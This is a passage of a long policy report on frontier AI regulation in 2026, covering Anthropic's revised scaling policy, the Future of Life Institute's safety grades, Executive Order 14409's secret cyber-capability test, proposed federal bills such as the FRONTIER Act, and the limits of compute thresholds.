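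Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research. Both promises depend on its competitors. It will delay as needed if it has a significant lead over them and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

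Suppose three companies are about to have a highly capable model: Anthropic, a careful rival and a careless one. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead. The second does not apply either, because the careless company lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but it has not promised to. This mixed case is probably the most likely, and it is also the one in which a binding promise would require the greatest sacrifice.

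Anthropic can now also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with more reporting. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Outsiders must review any risk report that covers highly capable models and leaves important information out of its public version. These changes let the public see more of what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

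Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold described AI that significantly helps a team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The new threshold requires only damage comparable to the pandemic's, but the AI must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, which is a more demanding test of the model.

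Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) revised the definition of a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. For the second test, Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress. It gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient:

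3 × 3 = 9.

Two years of progress in one would then mean

9 × 9 = 81.

The threshold is therefore 81 times as much effective compute in a year, not 18 times. Anthropic also decided not to count AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have fallen to a factor of three without AI, and automated research brings it back to nine, the second test is not met. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate does not indicate. The rule makes sense for this purpose, but it means that AI could be doing most of the research before the test is met.

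Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised several companies' retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. The strongest point against Anthropic is that it gave up its promise before it had to choose between safety and its competitive position, so nobody found out whether the promise would have held. In its favour, Anthropic announced the change openly and gave detailed reasons, including some that did not flatter it. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who follows the company closely, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that one can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

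Meta's new framework is weaker in a similar place. In the old one, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence now commits Meta only to implementing the measures in a table. Elsewhere, Meta writes that it would develop or deploy a model that substantially contributes to a catastrophic scenario once safeguards are in place and validated. This still implies that Meta would wait, but less plainly than the old promise did.

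By the autumn Anthropic was moving back towards restraint. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) that a company roadmap dated 19 October included plans for a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would place outside evaluators inside companies and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but argued that companies needed to slow down.

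Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

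The delay slightly weakens both sides' arguments. Critics had feared that Anthropic would not hold back without a binding promise, but it did. Anthropic had argued that pausing alone could be self-defeating, yet it paused without waiting for its competitors to agree. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares even rose on the news, though a six-week delay is too short to show much about how a long one would affect the company. Nolan also noted that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

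### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, safety frameworks, has separate indicators for how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Seven experts read the evidence for each company and gave each area a grade from A to F against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

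| Company | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade | Criticism or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | Restore the pause commitments; use numerical thresholds |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Unclear who can halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta | C- | D+ | Needs a way to audit the framework |
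| xAI | D | F | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to release decisions |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No published framework |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No published framework |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

The institute concluded that several companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the documents had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The complaint about thresholds is only partly fair, because Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests that a precise threshold doesn't help much when the tests can't measure the danger. The other two complaints are easier to address, since a company can hire an independent auditor and name the person who decides without waiting for scientific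 advances.

The institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, though its B- may seem generous so soon after the company dropped its main promise. Anthropic also came first when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in 2025, but both results are comparisons within a weak field.

The lowest grades are the least reliable. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation, since none of the three has published a framework, yet it gives DeepSeek an F for frameworks and the other two a D-. The reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which sponsored SB 53, and the institute itself campaigns against extreme risks from AI.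 The institute's evidence ends on 3 June, four weeks before xAI published its current framework, so xAI's D applies to an earlier version.

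## The federal return to the term in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's order on AI safety. The new order introduced the official term "covered frontier model" for AI that passes a secret threshold on a test of hacking ability. Trump invited developers to cooperate with the government and ruled out compulsory licences. But within four weeks his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of a third. That summer, members of Congress proposed a law that would adopt the states' definition of a frontier model and stop the states from enforcing most of their own rules.

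### Cyber capabilities and the abandoned signing

In April Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an intruder can exploit. Such a model helps whoever gets it first, whether they are defenders repairing their own systems or criminals and hostile governments trying to break in.

This probably moved the administration, judging by the order the White House issued. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of military and civilian computer systems. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute patches. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't mention biological or chemical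 weapons, which had been among the main dangers in earlier definitions of frontier AI.

Trump had a similar draft ready but pulled it back on 21 May, according to an opinion article in the American Courant. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says he did so because he found the draft too regulatory. It describes the final text as almost the same as a leaked version of the draft, with one major change, a cut in the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. The shorter period matters commercially because leading developers release new models every few months, and a 90-day wait could use up much of a model's time as one of the best.

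The post counts the signing as a win for officials who worry about safety, but criticizes the order itself. It argues that the order makes it easier to introduce licensing later, and that classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system is "egregious" when most employees of AI companies have no security clearance.

### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency.

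The first part is a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A test might require a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on the test, but it prevents independent researchers from checking whether the test measures anything useful. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

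The Director of the NSA then sets the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting other officials. The order gives no number for the threshold and does not describe what a model above it can do. It also does not make clear who decides whether a particular model has passed the threshold.

The remaining steps depend on the developer, which can ask the government to determine whether a model still in development meets the designation. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together to make critical infrastructure more secure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get access.

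The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although many summaries describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 September and plans to give it to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. The government could have the model from 1 September. The partners would then find and fix flaws in their own systems before the developer released the model to the public. The order doesn't set the length of this second stage or specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds in the first stage.

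The section's last clause states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models, including frontier models. The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part.

Biden required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to give the government access to them. Trump made cooperation voluntary but asked for access to the models themselves, from which the government can learn much more than from a report. Trump's definition also covers a narrower range of capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, however much compute its developer had used.

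A test measures a dangerous ability directly, which answers one common complaint about compute thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* argues that either kind of trigger should serve only as a first screen, after which regulators would also consider other dangerous capabilities, changes made after training and how the developer releases the model. The term itself still draws suspicion, and the law and policy forum Just Security called "frontier models" a piece of tech jargon "with its own sketchy origin story".

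### The action against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model.

American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". An AI company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its chatbot, which is probably why Americans also lost access to the models under a ban on foreign users. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days.

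The legal basis for such a ban is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's future answers don't exist yet, and that the export bureau has said potential access of this kind is not a release of technology. The government could have tried to control the models themselves, but the category for model weights came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The essay treats that rule as rescinded, but it was still on the books in March 2026, though unenforced. Reviving it would still have been awkward because officials had publicly disowned it, and letting someone chat with a model doesn't give them its weights.

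Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also raises the suspicion that officials were not very frightened by the model and wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the administration for almost a year over the military use of its models.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

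OpenAI's experience makes the second account less convincing, though it doesn't rule it out. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, the company limited the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that he had wondered since 12 June whether the government was singling Anthropic out, and that the news about GPT-5.6 convinced him it was not.

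OpenAI agreed to a slower release before its models were widely available, whereas the government made Anthropic withdraw products that customers were already using. OpenAI's release looks much like the process in the order, with government vetting followed by access for a group of trusted partners, although officials had not finished designing that process.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says they reportedly finished it in early August, close to the deadline, but kept it private. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. By then the public did not know where the threshold was or which models had passed it. Any state official can look up who counts as a large frontier developer under California law and check the company's revenue, but nobody outside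 the government and the companies involved can do anything similar with the federal category.

### Whether this is licensing

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. Commentators with very different politics had reached the same conclusion by late June. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours technological progress and light regulation, called it involuntary preapproval.

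In the order, the government calls both the framework and the clearinghouse "voluntary" and denies any intention of creating a licence. Just Security supports part of this position. Trump cited no statute that would let him require permits, and Congress had not passed one, so courts would probably stop any formal permit system quickly.

The clause on licensing limits only section 3 of the order. It does not cover export controls, which rest on other laws, so the action against Anthropic did not violate it. By its terms, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that believed the government was running a licensing system could not sue under the clause.

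A developer deciding in August whether to decline the government's invitation would have known all this, and also that Anthropic had lost the use of its two best models for 19 days. The developer could legally refuse but could not predict the consequences.

The critics are therefore right that the system was not fully voluntary, but "licensing" implies clearer rules than it had. Under a normal licensing system, a company knows which products need a licence, gets a decision that it can appeal and can then sell the product with some confidence. None of this is visible in the federal system. The events of June better fit what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls "shadow AI policy", a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Transformer similarly called the system arbitrary and "post-hoc". It agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,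 but not in this way.

### Preemption before the new bills

The administration was also trying to use federal law to override, or preempt, the state laws that imposed the only binding frontier AI duties in the United States. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, without any federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

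Trump then turned to an executive order, signing *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous. Some states with such laws could lose federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

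A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so state definitions stayed in force unless a court struck them down. Illinois still passed SB 315 five months after the order. Trump needed Congress to get rid of the state laws altogether.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on covered frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It covers subjects ranging from AI literacy to liquid cooling, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the frontier rules matter most for many companies.

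The draft would require frontier developers to prepare risk plans before releasing models, hire outside auditors and report to the government. It would also make CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, permanent by law. In exchange, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people use the models.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office, which said that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping a role in enforcement. Roll Call notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three laws.

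The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. In its view, the withdrawal of Fable had shown why the country needed an open and legally sound system.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. They introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees.

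The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but it classifies companies differently. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A very large one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

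Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model. One is a start-up that has earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years. The other is an industrial group that earns $20 billion a year but has spent only $400 million on AI. The state laws put their heavier duties on the industrial group and the lighter ones on the start-up. The FRONTIER Act would do the opposite. This makes more sense because spending on AI is a much better indicator of what a company's models are like than its income from selling machinery.

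Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an independent audit every year. Illinois has similar requirements, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks instead of leaving their contents entirely to companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The state laws don't multiply the penalty for breaking a framework by the number of days.

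The FRONTIER Act also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a company has to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack under it.

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is a strange choice for the compute threshold, because algorithms keep improving and a regulator is at least as likely to need to lower it as to raise it.

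The very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill would not license the models themselves. The quoted phrase is the first term defined in the June draft, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

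Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is the first American proposal to tell outsiders what standard to judge a company by, but the standard may not be very demanding. Suppose a verifier believes that a model has one chance in 10,000 of causing a pandemic that kills a million people:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths.

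If the verifier also expects the model to speed up medical research enough to save a few thousand lives, the model passes. Both figures would be little more than guesses, and the company would have a strong incentive to argue for a high estimate of the benefits.

### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If a verifier concluded that a model posed such a risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

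A provisional order from the Secretary takes effect immediately, and the Secretary can skip the usual warning if the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

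Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable, with almost no judicial check. But the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. Under these rules, an action like the one in June would have been much easier to understand and challenge.

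An order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, however little compute they used, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling a copy. New York had removed its test for distilled models a few months earlier, and this provision would bring the idea back in a narrower form.

Obernolte and Trahan seem to have had the June events in mind. Their bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not use export controls for that purpose. The bill would not necessarily stop officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreigners.

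### What the companies proposed

On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law and then preempt the states on the same risks. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, the California law, but now wanted to use it as a basis for the national one.

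OpenAI also proposed going further than the states. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable frontier models before their release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not set the threshold for which models would count as the most capable.

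The Institute for Security and Technology found that the requirement would bind only as much as CAISI's capacity allowed, since an understaffed agency would keep missing deadlines. It also warned that the country could lose working state laws years before it had a working federal system. Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but tests for loss of control or self-improving AI don't exist yet, and there are too few qualified assessors.

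Anthropic took a different position on blocking releases. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, it proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The regime would let the government stop or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. Two days later the government forced a withdrawal, though not through the kind of process Anthropic had proposed.

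In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates found Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

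The court's role is an important difference between Anthropic's bill and the FRONTIER Act. Under H.R. 9925, an order takes effect before a judge reviews it, whereas under Anthropic's bill a dangerous model could stay available during litigation. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June, but its bill was hard to reconcile with the aviation-style regime it had praised four months earlier. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

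### The Senate talks

By September, senators were negotiating a separate bill. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. They had published no text, so the bill's contents are known only from Reuters' interviews with aides and others close to the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises those interviews.

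The bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation for developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. It would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", a relative description like the one in the Seoul pledge. It would also override state AI laws.

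A duty of care would go further than the state laws, which mainly punish a developer for failing to publish something or for breaking its own framework. Under a duty of care, a developer could break the law by building a model carelessly, even if it had filed every document on time.

The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had made her concerns public. Gold still considered the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on it before the August recess.

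| Proposal | Date and sponsors in 2026 | Term and trigger | Main duties and powers | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | 2 June; OpenAI | "Most capable frontier models"; threshold left open | Frameworks, audits, incident reports; federal tests before release, with no power to block | Preempted |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 4 June; Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Frontier developers, with a $500 million size threshold | Risk plans, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Preempted for three years |
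| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July; Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Frontier model, above 10^26 operations; tiers by revenue and AI spending | Frameworks, audits, incident reports; licensed verifiers; emergency orders | Preempted on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senate draft | September; Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Duty of care; power to block releases | Preempted |
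| Anthropic's bill | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic | Imminent catastrophic risk, for the power to block | Outside evaluators without licences; blocking through a court | Some preempted; wording to change |

### What would happen to the state definitions

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. If none does, the definitions in California, New York and Illinois stay as they are. Executive Order 14409 doesn't affect them, because it uses "covered frontier model" only for its own purposes. A model could therefore count as frontier under California law but not at the NSA, or the other way round.

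The FRONTIER Act would replace the state definitions with similar federal ones. It would keep the training threshold of 10^26 operations but drop the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules if they opted in. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the bill preempts state rules only on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

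The word "new" in the preemption clause could cause a dispute. States may not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, and California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not new. A court might well reject that argument, since Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the other two laws. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

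The bill also has the timing problem that the Institute for Security and Technology found in OpenAI's plan. Its section on state laws has no delayed start of its own, but companies would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. For part of that year, a developer might have no framework that any government could enforce.

The June draft would have replaced the state laws for only three years, after which states could regulate again. The Senate bill might replace the 10^26 threshold with a test of capability, depending on how the negotiators define the most advanced models. A moratorium like the one the Senate rejected in 2025 would stop states from enforcing their definitions without replacing them. The only federal category would then be the covered frontier model, which has a secret threshold and no published duties.

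## Which models the legal definitions catch and miss

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier rules based on the number of operations used to train a model and then on its developer's revenue. The federal government uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability. Applied to the same models, these three triggers give different results.

### Four invented models

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A rival with the same revenue, which has never trained anything above 10^26, makes a reasoning model with 4 × 10^25. The rival's model is unremarkable when it answers at once, but matches the large model when it can work on a problem for hours. A start-up with $60 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A firm with $5 million in revenue uses 5 × 10^24 operations to distil a larger model into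 a small one that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers.

The threshold of the classified test is secret, so the last column of the table gives only the conditions under which each model might pass it.

| Model | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue over $500 million | Classified cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big model, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, so the full state duties apply | Only if it is good enough at hacking |
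| Reasoning model, 4 × 10^25 | No, because computing done in use doesn't count | Yes, but revenue matters only if the company has also trained a frontier model | Perhaps, if it hacks well and the testers let it reason for long enough |
| Start-up's model, 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes, narrowly | No, so only the lighter state duties apply | Only if it is good enough at hacking |
| Distilled model, 5 × 10^24 | No, by a factor of 20 | No | Probably, if the government tests it |

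The state laws do not cover the reasoning model or the distilled model, although the distilled model is the most clearly dangerous of the four. The federal test could cover both, but it might exclude the big model, and meeting the test triggers no published duties.

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would cover every model here except the distilled one. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is covered by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The maker of the reasoning model could try this with scores from tests in which the model answers quickly, so a regulator would have to insist on tests with long reasoning.

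### How many models exceed 10^26

Most public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI. Its mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 operations, but it gave only two of them a figure above 10^26. These were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

The figure for Grok-3 is fairly reliable. Even if the true number were a third of the estimate, the model would exceed the threshold, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is almost certainly wrong to state that no current model meets it. Epoch labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may be above or below the threshold.

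If a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch calculates the compute from the model's size and data or from the hardware. Otherwise it has to work backwards from test scores. It takes models whose compute it knows, fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, reads off what a new model's scores imply, and takes the median across the tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put the estimate for the start-up's model at either

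1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25

or

1.2 × 10^26 × 2.2 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26,

so an outsider couldn't tell whether California's law applied to it. Other estimates are much rougher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* warns that records it labels speculative may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

Epoch doesn't estimate training compute from test scores for reasoning models, because the extra computing they do when answering raises their scores. It therefore gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so outsiders have to use cruder methods. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one recent model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, more than twice Epoch's largest known run.

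Forecasts of the count depend on the same data. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Their 90% range for models above 10^26 FLOP was 3 to 11 by the end of 2025, 12 to 38 by the end of 2026 and 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

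Grok-3, Grok 4 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 make two or three models by the summer of 2025, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for that year. But this count leaves out later releases and every model whose compute Epoch couldn't estimate, so it is weak evidence of whether the forecast was too high. There seems to be no public count good enough to check the range for the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning found that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data that included those years, so this was an easier test than forecasting later years.

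Even the count of models already released can change. Kumar and Manning took a figure of two models above 10^26 from Epoch in April 2025. Epoch's list a few months later also had two, but one was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May. Epoch had apparently moved one of the earlier two below the threshold.

Under the state laws, a company writes one safety framework however many models it trains, and Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under California's law. Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. That would be a serious burden if each model needed its own framework.

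### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it early. According to Kumar and Manning, Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was an effective first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* made a similar case, partly because compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type.

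This argument suited the years when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), frontier AI was relatively transparent, predictable and centralised during that period. Regulators could track the chips and electricity, and use scaling laws to estimate what a larger training run would produce.

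Some of these advantages remain. Developers still know the figure before training starts, and cost keeps most people out. At 56 million chip-hours per 10^26 operations, the start-up's run takes about 67 million chip-hours, which cost $134 million at $2 an hour.

But that barrier is getting lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If this continues and rental prices follow, the same run will cost about $40 million in three years.

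Developers can also measure compute more easily than anyone else can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators depend on figures the companies report themselves and have no independent technical way to verify them. The start-up could avoid a good deal of paperwork by reporting 9.8 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^26, and an estimate from test scores wouldn't reveal the false figure.

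### What training compute leaves out

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted. She thought they assumed a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence didn't support, and ignored improvements from how people use a model after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) largely accepts her case but still considers thresholds useful for a first screening.

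Support for Hooker's argument came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Other leading developers soon built models that reason at length too.

A model can also be larger without being much more capable. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

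Later stages of training also take a larger share of the computing than they used to. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, the usual view was that the first stage took about 99%. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%. California's law handles this shift reasonably well because it counts the later stages toward the total, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes.

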